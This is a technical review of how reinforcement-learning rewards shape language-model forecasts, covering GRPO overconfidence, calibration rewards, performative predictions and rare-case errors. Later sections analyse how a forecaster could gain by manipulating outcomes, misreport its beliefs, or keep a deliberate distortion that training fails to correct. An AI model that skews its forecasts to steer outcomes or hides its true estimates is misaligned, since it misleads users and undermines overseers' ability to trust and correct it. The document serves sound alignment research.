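A model that honestly reports 70% is then pulled towards 84%. Once it reports 84%, the target becomes 93%, and the target keeps rising until the forecast reaches 100%. Forecasts that start below 50% fall to zero in the same way. This calculation applies to every smooth, strictly proper rule, so switching to another one doesn't help. It also supports a conjecture by Bereket and Leskovec, who checked the log and Brier scores numerically and expected other strictly proper rules to behave the same way.

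The distortion may not appear at the start of training. In a simulation of an event with a true chance of 70%, Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO gave nearly correct advantages while forecasts were spread evenly across the whole range, but began to overrate extreme forecasts once they clustered around 70%. With three or more outcomes, the shifted target can also be flatter than the true distribution or move probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues show that it becomes sharper when the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads.

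### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect on 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes". In place of a language model, they used the log score to train a table of adjustable numbers that set how often it gave each forecast from 1% to 99% in each category. After training with standard GRPO, it forecast 1% for every category with a chance below 50% and 99% for every category with a chance above 50%.

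They compared it with GRPO without the division by the group's spread, and with two other methods that don't divide by the spread either. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average score of the others, and PPO trains a second model to predict the score and subtracts the prediction.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
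| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The gene experiments used real data from biologists who had turned down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measured the effects on human cells. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, had to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test genes were absent from the training data.

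Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. When Bereket and Leskovec treated every forecast above 50% as a "yes", all four methods were right 67 to 68% of the time. Their comparison slightly favours the other three methods, because they used the version of each with the best validation score but took standard GRPO's version from the same late step, long after its validation score had started to fall. The 0.292 therefore describes standard GRPO after prolonged training, and stopping earlier would probably have produced a better forecaster.

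Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison on world events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news and forecast 1,028 Polymarket questions, most of which had more than two possible outcomes. They tested it on 230 later events. The model forecast each event four times on each of several dates, for a total of 3,188 forecasts. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

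| Reward | Divided by the spread? | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model worse than no training. About half the Brier gap in the first pair comes from invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. But both gaps remained statistically significant when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts, while the share of questions on which the answer rated most likely was right did not differ significantly. Most of the loss came from poor calibration, because the forecasts were too extreme.

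The proof doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the answers in a group came from different searches and so used different evidence. Also, the confidence intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs. Still, the errors went in the predicted direction under both rewards, as they had in the gene experiments.

Training without the division improved the Brier score of Ye and colleagues' main model from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same search tools (0.624). To find the source of the gain, they saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and had both models forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Using the articles the trained model had found improved either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the improvement came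 from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that the proper score directly rewards. The trained model was still well behind the Polymarket crowd, with an average log score about 0.40 lower.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Many training programs penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers. Turtel and colleagues left out this penalty because it makes the objective a compromise between forecasting well and staying close to the reference.

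A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the forecast is the model's only output, and the reference model's forecasts follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. (The example ignores the limits at 0 and 1.) The trained model believes 0.8, the reward is the negative Brier score, and β is 0.02. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each report by exp(expected reward/β), so

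probability of reporting r ∝ exp(−(r − 0.5)²/0.08) · exp(−(r − 0.8)²/0.02).

The two factors are normal curves with variances of 0.04 and 0.01. Their product is also a normal curve, and its mean weights each centre by one over its variance:

(25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.8)/125 = 0.74.

The model therefore reports 0.74 on average when it believes the probability is 0.8, and its reports vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.09. The shift worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0036 and the variation worsens it by 0.008, but together they let the model avoid a larger penalty.

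In general, the average report moves a fraction β/(β + 2s²) of the way from the belief to the reference model's average forecast, where s is the standard deviation of the reference model's forecasts. The fraction is one fifth in this example. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, the average report would fall to 0.56. With the original standard deviation and β at 0.001, the weight Bereket and Leskovec used in the gene experiments, the average report would be 0.796.

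The pull towards the reference model shifts the optimum, but it can also prevent larger errors from overfitting if the training set is small and the reference model is well calibrated. However, because training penalises the model for departing from the reference, its reports may not match its beliefs.

### Clipping, floors and format penalties

When a program makes several updates from the same batch of answers, PPO and GRPO stop rewarding changes to a word's probability beyond a limit, often about 20%. This clipping could bias the forecasts, but Bereket and Leskovec found no sign that it did. On the artificial questions, tightening the limit from 20% to 0.1% left the calibration error of GRPO without the division at 0.005.

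Turtel and colleagues instead clip the forecast itself. This gives an honest report of a tiny risk the same score as a report of zero, so the honest report will not come out ahead however much data there is. Bereket and Leskovec's forecasters could only answer between 1% and 99%, so they could not honestly report a true chance of 0.1%.

When the log score has a floor, the gain from reporting zero for unlikely events grows with the number of options. Suppose a favourite has a 98% chance and twenty outsiders have 0.1% each, with the floor at 0.1%. Reporting zero for every outsider doesn't lower the score if one of them wins, because the floor gives the same score as an honest report. The forecaster can then add the outsiders' 2% to the favourite, which raises the expected log score by about 0.02. In the yes/no example with a chance of 0.05%, the gain was only 0.0005. Both of Ye and colleagues'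 log-reward runs used this floor, so the floor alone can't explain the difference between them, but it may have made both models' forecasts slightly more extreme.

Training programs also deduct points for answers that don't follow the required format. Ye and colleagues prove that these deductions don't change the best forecast if some policy can forecast optimally and pass every check. Honest probabilities add up to 1, for example, so deducting points for any other total doesn't penalize an honest forecast.

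When an invalid answer receives a fixed penalty instead of a forecast score, the size of the penalty matters. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of 50% has an expected reward of −0.25. If an invalid answer received −0.2, the model would do better by giving one whenever the chance was between about 28% and 72%. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by making an invalid answer score at least as badly as the worst valid forecast, for example −1 under the Brier reward.

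Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes format errors more disruptive. Suppose seven valid forecasts score around −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one invalid answer scores −1. The group's standard deviation rises to about 0.27, so after division the differences among the valid forecasts are about a fifth as large as they would be without the invalid answer.

### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

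A model that answers a question and then states its confidence has another way to improve its score, because it can choose which answer to be confident about. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes a reward that adds a point for being right. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

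reward = c − (q − c)².

The point for being right doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence is still p, the chance that the answer is correct. With that confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating its confidence honestly.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks this. The expected reward with honest confidence becomes

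p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. At 50%, it is −0.19. A model that is sure its answer is wrong, and says so, gets zero. It would therefore do better to give an obviously wrong answer than to attempt any question on which its best answer has less than a 65% chance. The stated confidence would be honest, but the answer would be useless.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves the general condition that, at any stated confidence, the penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being correct. This difference is at most 1 under the Brier score but has no limit under the log score. Limiting confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9% would cap the difference at about 6.9, so a correct answer would have to earn at least that many points.

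In the Brier version, the recommended weight is the largest that meets the condition. If the Brier term had twice the weight, the expected reward would be 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%, and deliberately wrong answers would again earn more than honest attempts. Even at the recommended weight, the incentive to try hard questions is weak. Improving the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 10% raises the expected reward by about 0.01, compared with 0.09 when the reward is correctness alone.

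In the experiments, RLCR improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other datasets, the average calibration error was 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone, 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.21 for RLCR. An error of 0.21 is still large, so the good calibration on the training task carried over only partly to other datasets.

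The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model trained on correctness was never trained to state its confidence. But prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model without this analysis had an error of 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. These runs left out the division by the group's spread, as did Turtel's earlier work on forecasting.

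A reward that is proper for the confidence in one answer doesn't train the probabilities of the other answers. OpenForecaster, a forecasting method with a similar reward, has the model give a single answer and a confidence level. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with this method and divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. The Brier score on their test was 0.765, worse than the model's 0.731 before retraining. The equal division probably explains part of the difference. The retrained model also used its research tools less, with 8.3 calls per forecast instead of 12.4.

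*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. Every correct answer earns a point, and the penalty is the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, each confidence has a third of the weight it has in RLCR, well below the level at which the reward would stop encouraging correct answers. On medical diagnosis, the lists covered more of the plausible conditions than repeated single answers did, but accuracy on a single chosen answer fell from 55% to 43%. The reward gives the same credit for a correct answer anywhere on the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first.

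### One model trained on five proper rewards

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper rule still mattered after they removed the known sources of bias, apart from the clipped forecasts. They did not use division by the spread or a reference-model penalty. The questions concerned news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and each training run had 200 steps of 32 questions. The starting model, questions, settings and number of steps were the same for every reward.

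Besides the Brier and log scores, they used three rules that weight the decision thresholds differently. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by the length of the forecast vector, and its weighting varies smoothly across the range of thresholds. The Beta(2,8) rule gives most weight to thresholds around 12%, and the Beta(8,8) rule to those around 50%.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) | Average words or word pieces written |
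|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. All five rewards improved every measure, and the improvement in Brier score was statistically significant for each. The differences among the first four rewards are much less certain, because the 965 test questions are too few to separate them reliably and each row comes from a single training run.

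Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. This time the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the order in the table. They also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). But calibration error in individual runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 with the log reward and from 0.059 to 0.073 with the Brier reward, so three runs of each are only weak evidence of a difference. An honest forecaster would get a calibration error of up to about 0.03 on this test by chance, so the log-trained models have little room to improve.

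Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model of the forecasts to split each improvement into lower bias, more information and less random noise. Brier training added more information, while log training removed more noise, and this difference persisted across the seeds. This matters to a user who can ask the model the same question several times, because combining the answers also removes noise. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model, and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the log-trained one.

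Beta(8,8) gave the worst calibration, probably because it puts so little weight on low thresholds. Its weight at a threshold of 5% is about 100,000 times smaller than at 50%, so a model whose estimate is 10% loses less than a millionth of a point by reporting 0.1%. The rule is strictly proper, so the honest report is still the best one, but the incentive is strong only near 50% and gives almost no training signal about unlikely events. More than 70% of the questions resolved "no", so many of the forecasts should have been low.

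The model trained on Beta(8,8) also had the worst score of the five under the Beta(8,8) rule itself, at −0.111. The Brier-trained model had the best, at −0.108. This suggests that the Beta(8,8) reward was hard to learn from, because a model that had simply specialised in what its reward measured should have scored well on that measure. Each rule had only one run, with the same settings, so it is unclear whether more training or better settings would have closed the gap.

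### Slack, shifted optima and intent

How performance changes during training helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. When the optimum has shifted, more training can make the honest score worse. In Ye and colleagues' runs with the division, both proper scores got worse as training went on, and standard GRPO's validation score fell in the gene experiments. A reference-model penalty or a floor under the log score also shifts the optimum.

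All five rewards used by Turtel and colleagues favour the honest report, except at the clipped extremes. The trained models differ mostly because a limited number of noisy updates left each of them some distance from that report. More questions and longer training should narrow these gaps, though extremely slowly where a rule gives as little signal as Beta(8,8) does near the ends of the scale.

None of these distortions is evidence that a model meant to mislead. Bereket and Leskovec's artificial forecaster was a table of numbers with no beliefs or goals, and standard GRPO still trained it to report near-certainty. The same arithmetic is enough to explain overconfidence in a large language model, because an update strengthens whatever text received a high advantage, even if the model has no information about how the training program calculated it.

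These experiments also compare forecasts with outcomes and don't separately measure what the model believes. A model that reports 99% after training may still believe the probability is 70%, or training may have changed its belief along with its report. Betting questions like those of Smolin and Wilder could help distinguish these cases. If the model consistently chose bets that fit 70% while stating 99%, that would show that its report differed from its belief, but not that it chose to exaggerate, since training can reward a habit of exaggerating the stated number.

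## What if the forecast influences the outcome?

A published forecast can change what it predicts. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may help cause one, and a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers down another road. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if the report doesn't affect the event's probability. When it does, even an exact, strictly proper score generally rewards a false report.

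Let f(r) be the event's probability after the forecaster reports r and people react to the report. An honest report is then a fixed point of f, meaning a report r for which f(r) = r.

Suppose f(r) = 0.3 + 0.2r, so that raising the forecast by ten points makes the event two points more likely. The fixed point is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The expected Brier score is

f(r)(1 − f(r)) + (r − f(r))² = 0.3 − 0.4r + 0.6r²,

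which is lowest at r = 0.333.

| Report | Probability after the report | Uncertainty of the event | Regret | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2344 | 0 | 0.2344 |
| 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.2322 | 0.0011 | 0.2333 |

A lower report makes the event less likely and therefore more predictable. This raises the expected score by more than the small loss of accuracy reduces it, so the report with the highest expected score is lower than the accurate one.

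### The pull towards predictable outcomes

Under the Brier and log scores, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest when the event's probability is 50% and highest when it is 0% or 100%. A forecaster who can influence the event therefore gains by pushing its probability away from 50%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe an AI that predicts bank runs for a newspaper's readers. In their example, the chance of a run after a report r is

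r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest 10% and an honest 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, and an honest 60% has one of 0.24. But the best report is 100%. It makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054. A forecaster that cares only about its score will therefore announce a certain bank run, although it could have honestly announced a 10% risk.

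Some strictly proper rules have an asymmetric G. Under these rules, the forecaster may gain by making "yes" more likely whatever its starting probability, even when this makes the outcome less certain.

### How large is the error?

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed in a model of yes/no predictions that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in that model. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the relation between report and outcome more generally. For a yes/no question with smooth f and G, their condition for the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, becomes

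r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r)/G″(r).

The error is the slope of the influence times the slope of G, divided by the curvature of G. This formula resembles the earlier result for a weak outside interest, because influence gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome.

A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best report only if G is flat there or a small change in the report has no effect on the event. Under the Brier score, G is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied family, the best report is almost never such a fixed point. This holds for any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough.

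Adding a term to the score that depends only on the outcome normally doesn't change the forecaster's incentives, but it does when the report affects the outcome. In the first example, adding 0.25 to the score whenever the event happens gives G a slope of zero at 0.375 and makes honesty optimal. However, the designer must already know the fixed point to choose that amount.

For the Brier score, the formula reduces to

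r − f(r) = f′(r) · (r − 0.5).

If the slope of f is never steeper than α, the error is at most α/2, or ten percentage points when α = 0.2. Some events reach this bound. For example, when f(r) = 0.1 + 0.2r, the honest report is 12.5%, but the best report is 0%, which makes the true probability 10%. Under the log score, the bound is about 0.22α, or 4.5 points when α = 0.2. The best report for the same event is then 8%, which makes the true probability 11.6%.

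If α is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best Brier report lies within α/(2(1 − α)) of it. This bound becomes useless as α approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule, the best report can then be almost at the opposite end of the scale from the fixed point, yet still close to the true probability it brings about.

A forecast with little influence on the outcome creates only a weak incentive to misreport. If the slope in the first example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, with the same fixed point, the best report would be 0.26 percentage points too low and would gain only 0.0000065. The error is roughly proportional to the influence, and the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the influence, so the gain from a single such forecast might be too small to affect training.

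Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the Brier-optimal report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. But the forecast's influence was strong in these cases. The reported figures imply that it averaged about 0.56, compared with 0.2 on the same scale in the first example. The simulations therefore show that large errors are possible, but they don't show that ordinary forecasts would have them.

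### Better rules for two outcomes, and a limit for three

For yes/no questions, the designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a G whose curvature is large compared with its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp), for which the error is at most α/K. With α = 0.2 and K = 20, it is at most one percentage point.

The drawback is a very uneven incentive. Under that rule, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much at a belief of 75% as at 25%, so a model would get almost no training signal about unlikely events. A symmetric curve with the same guarantee is less uneven. The ratio is about 74 between beliefs of 75% and 50%, though still about 11,000 between 100% and 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee must be uneven, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error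 shrinks.

The exponential rule also gives the forecaster an incentive to choose the fixed point where "yes" is most likely. A newspaper using it to predict bank runs should therefore define the event as "no run".

With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given strength of influence. The model can change its report along a contour of G while the resulting probabilities shift to where G is higher. Making G steeper increases both the penalty for that misreport and the gain from it, so the designer cannot make the penalty outweigh the gain.

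When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is proven to be at least about 0.013 times the influence. The Brier score's error is guaranteed to be at most 0.82 times the influence, so a much better rule may exist for three outcomes, even though a perfect one doesn't.

Another option is to reduce each forecaster's influence. If people react to the average of 100 equally weighted forecasts, and each forecaster maximises only its own score, the bound on each one's error in equilibrium is a hundredth of the bound for a single forecaster.

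### Forecasting each possible action

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any forecast above 50% makes the true probability 0, and any other makes it 100%. (A fixed point always exists if f is continuous, but here it jumps.)

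*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) avoids this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each possible action. The honest forecasts are then 100% without distancing and 0% with it, whatever the government decides. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. The first condition fails if the forecast also frightens people into staying at home.

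Honest forecasts are now possible, but an ordinary score still doesn't reward them. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%, and the user picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user picks A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the user picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The false forecast for A is never scored because the user never tries A, and the user's chance of success drops from 50% to 25%.

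Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no useful score of the ordinary kind rewards honesty for every way the forecasts might determine the action. This holds even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

### Subtracting the unavoidable uncertainty

The forecaster gains by steering the user towards a more predictable outcome, so one fix is to stop rewarding predictability. If r is the forecast and p is the true probability under the chosen action, subtracting p(1 − p) from the expected Brier score leaves only the regret, (r − p)², which is zero for an honest forecast however predictable the event is.

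The scorer doesn't know p but can estimate the regret from repeated cases. With two independent outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, that follow the same forecast and the same action, the estimate is

(r − Y₁)(r − Y₂).

Its average is exactly (r − p)², because the two errors are independent. With n outcomes, of which a share s are "yes", Boeken and colleagues use

(r − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

This is the fair Brier correction with the roles reversed, because the scorer has several outcomes and one stated probability instead of one outcome and several samples.

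The method also works for the unconditional forecast in the first example. The expected penalty becomes (0.8r − 0.3)², which is zero only at r = 0.375. The limit for three outcomes applies to rules that score one outcome at a time, so the method doesn't contradict it. The method needs at least two observed outcomes for each action taken, so it suits a medical tool that gives the same forecast for many similar patients, but it cannot score a forecast of a single election.

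The forecaster no longer gains by misleading the user about untested actions, but it loses nothing either. If it again says 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, the user picks B and the penalty is zero, the same as for honest forecasts. Honesty becomes the only optimal strategy if every action has some chance of being taken.

### Weighting by inverse probability

The other repair divides each score by the probability that the user would take the action they took. An action with a 10% chance counts ten times as much when it occurs, which makes up for its rarity. On average, every action then has equal weight, and the forecaster cannot improve its score by changing which one the user prefers.

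In the example of the two plans, suppose the user picks the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. Without weighting, the false forecasts still get a better (lower) expected Brier score than honest ones, 0.203 against 0.244. With weighting, the honest forecasts score better, with 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 against 0.5275 for the false ones.

This method requires the user to take every action, including apparently bad ones, with some positive probability. Choosing plan B 10% of the time lowers the overall chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Choosing it 1% of the time lowers that chance by less, but plan B's scores then get a weight of 100, which makes the total much noisier.

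Boeken and colleagues describe a third method, which rewards the forecaster for how well the user's decision turns out and adds a small proper score for the chosen action. The designer must know the smallest possible difference in value between two actions to keep the proper score small enough that it never outweighs the benefit of a better decision.

### Bias and variance

For the first repair, the scorer needs an unbiased estimate of the regret, or of the average uncertainty if it subtracts that from the ordinary score. For the second, it needs to know the action probabilities or have an unbiased estimate of the whole weighted score. An unbiased estimate of an action's probability isn't enough, because dividing by a noisy number introduces bias. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weighted score exists when the probabilities are unknown.

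Bias matters because it can depend on the report. If the scorer uses (r − s)² without the correction, the average penalty is (r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))/n, so 1/n of the incentive to make the event predictable remains. With ten outcomes per forecast, the best report in the first example is 0.371 instead of 0.375.

Variance doesn't change the best report, because properness concerns only the average score, but it determines how much data a learner needs to find that report. For an honest forecast of 50%, the two-outcome estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, a hundred times the average penalty for a five-point error. With 100 outcomes, the standard deviation falls to 0.0036, close to that penalty.

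### Resolved questions and deployed forecasts

Training on questions that have already resolved removes the incentive to influence outcomes, because the model's reports can't change them. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters this way. The forecasts can still be wrong once people react to them. If the event in the first example happened 30% of the time when nobody published a forecast, the model will learn to report 30%, and publishing that forecast raises the probability to 36%. This six-point error is larger than the error in the Brier-optimal report, but the score didn't reward it.

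Retraining on the new outcomes doesn't necessarily bring the incentive back. If each version learns only the frequency that followed the previous version's forecasts, the reports go from 30% to 36%, 37.2% and 37.44%, approaching the fixed point. In the bank-run example, retraining from 55% leads to 10%, and from 65% to 90%. Which fixed point the reports reach depends on the starting point, not the score, which is one reason Oesterheld and colleagues think such systems would probably be safer.

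The incentive returns when the training method credits a report with the outcome it helped to cause. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this happens with policy gradients, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO, if the model's reports affect the outcomes used to score them. Their argument is theoretical, without training experiments. In the first example, a model that sometimes publishes 37.5% and sometimes 33.3% will score 0.001 better with 33.3%, so training will favour it. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 150,000 independent cases for each report, which a widely used service could collect.

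How the program compares reports also matters. Suppose it generates both forecasts for the same case, publishes one at random and scores both against the resulting outcome. If it publishes 33.3%, the true probability is 36.7%, and 37.5% gets the better expected score because it is closer. If it publishes 37.5%, that forecast is exactly right and again gets the better expected score. Both forecasts benefit equally from a more predictable outcome, so predictability doesn't affect which one scores better. GRPO could therefore favour the honest report when all forecasts in a group are scored against one outcome, and the false report when each forecast has its own outcome.

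Choosing between models can restore the incentive to influence outcomes even if each model was trained without it. If a developer deploys two versions to separate groups of users and keeps the one with the better live Brier score, the version that makes its users' outcomes more predictable has an advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about an automated search that ranks training methods by their accumulated scores.

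## Could a trained model distort its forecasts on purpose without being corrected?

A trained model could in principle distort its forecasts on purpose without being corrected, but slack alone would not make it do so. Slack keeps the penalty for small misreports low but gives a model no reason to make them. To exploit slack deliberately, a model needs an aim that the false forecast serves, such as getting an action approved. It also needs a better estimate than the one it reports, because a model that believes its own false forecast is mistaken rather than distorting it on purpose. Training must also leave the behaviour in place.

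Strong models probably have a better estimate than a distorted forecast would give, since Smolin and Wilder found signs of hidden beliefs that could differ from what a model reports. It is much less clear whether models have lasting aims that a false forecast would serve.

Under an exact proper score, the average update moves even a slightly distorted forecast back towards the honest report. This correction is weak for small distortions, and chance variation in the outcomes can outweigh it. With 7,076 training questions, the number Turtel and colleagues used, the penalty for a uniform shift of less than about two points is smaller than two standard errors. But chance variation isn't biased in either direction, so it could erase a small distortion as easily as preserve it. A deliberate distortion is more likely to last if it earns a higher reward than the honest report (a shifted optimum),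 or if it appears only in situations that training hardly covers.

### Good on average, bad in rare cases

A low average loss says little about rare situations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how bad forecasts can get there. They study models that predict a sequence one step at a time, as language models do. Each sequence comes from one of many environments, meaning processes that generate data, and each environment has a weight w in the training mix. The ideal predictor starts from these weights and updates them as the sequence unfolds. A trained model only approximates it, with an excess log loss of at most η bits per sequence on average. In an environment of weight w, the model's total squared error is then at most about

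1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The ideal predictor also needs time to identify its environment, which accounts for log₂(1/w). The approximation adds η/w, which can be far larger.

Suppose an environment has a weight of 1 in 10,000, and its sequences begin with an opening that no other environment produces, followed by an endless run of "no". After the opening, the ideal predictor assigns 100% to each "no". If a model instead assigns 50% for the next 100 steps, each of these forecasts adds one bit of loss, but only in one sequence out of 10,000, so the average loss rises by 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 bits. If the allowed excess loss is η = 0.01 bits, the model's forecasts can therefore be off by 50 percentage points 100 times in a row.

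This barely shows in the average. Li and Teng prove that the excess squared error, averaged over environments by weight, is at most about 0.7η, or 0.007 here. They also prove that errors of order η/w can occur in infinitely many environments, however small η is. That proof uses a mix of every process a computer program can simulate, where each extra bit in a process's shortest program roughly halves its weight.

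A developer can reduce the problem by training more on rare cases that matter. If a share λ of training goes to an important family of environments, the approximation part of the bound falls to order η/λ, provided the model still comes within η of the ideal on the new mix. This condition may be hard to verify. With finite data, the expected excess log loss can be infinite, because a model may give zero probability to an outcome that never appeared in training.

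### When someone acts on the forecasts

Situations may also be rare in the training data because an agent that uses the model's forecasts to choose actions may take actions that were unusual there. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. Let κ be the largest ratio of how often the agent reaches a situation to how often that situation occurs in the training data. The approximation part of the bound then grows from η/w to κη/w.

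If the bad forecasts in the example appear only after an action that the agent always takes but that occurs in just 1% of training sequences, their average penalty in training falls to a hundredth of what it was.

| Where the bad forecasts appear | Share of training sequences | 50% forecasts of a certainty allowed by 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| In the rare environment | 0.01% | 100 |
| In the rare environment, after the unusual action | 0.0001% | 10,000 |
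| In the rare environment, after raising its share of training to 1% | 1% | 1 |

The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. If the model sees nothing before any of its forecasts that distinguishes the rare environment from the others, training in the other environments covers the same situations. The rare environment's low weight then doesn't matter, and the approximation error is at most of order κη.

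An error that rarely comes up in training can still matter if a planner uses the model, because the planner may choose the actions that lead to it. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of yes/no choices, and every series but one has a 50% chance of success. The exception has a 25% chance, but the model predicts 75%. If the agent makes 20 random choices in each training run, the exceptional series comes up about once in a million runs, and the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. A planner that picks the series with the highest predicted chance of success will choose this one.

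Rare errors also weaken safety rules that depend on a threshold. Suwandi considers an agent that hands control to a human mentor when its predicted value is too low. If the average excess loss is η, the excess after an event of probability p can be as large as η/p. For an event that happens once in 1,000 sequences, an average excess of 0.001 bits therefore allows an excess of 1 bit after the event, enough for the model to report 50% for an outcome that is certain. An approximate agent can still be unsafe even if it hands over control exactly when the ideal agent would. In another example, neither agent calls the mentor, but in one of two equally likely environments the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails.

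Both papers construct their bad predictors by hand. They show that a low average loss can't rule out large distortions in rare situations, whether deliberate or accidental, but they don't show how likely training is to produce such distortions. Suwandi notes that the bounds do not explain how trained networks behave.

### The LawZero safety argument

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is trying to build the Scientist AI, a forecaster with no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a prior. They call a forecast honest if it approximates this posterior and doesn't depend on the effects the forecast will have, though an honest forecast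 can still be mistaken.

The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the model can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it rewards or selects a model for the effects of its forecasts. When the system is in use, the model estimates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and a guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).)

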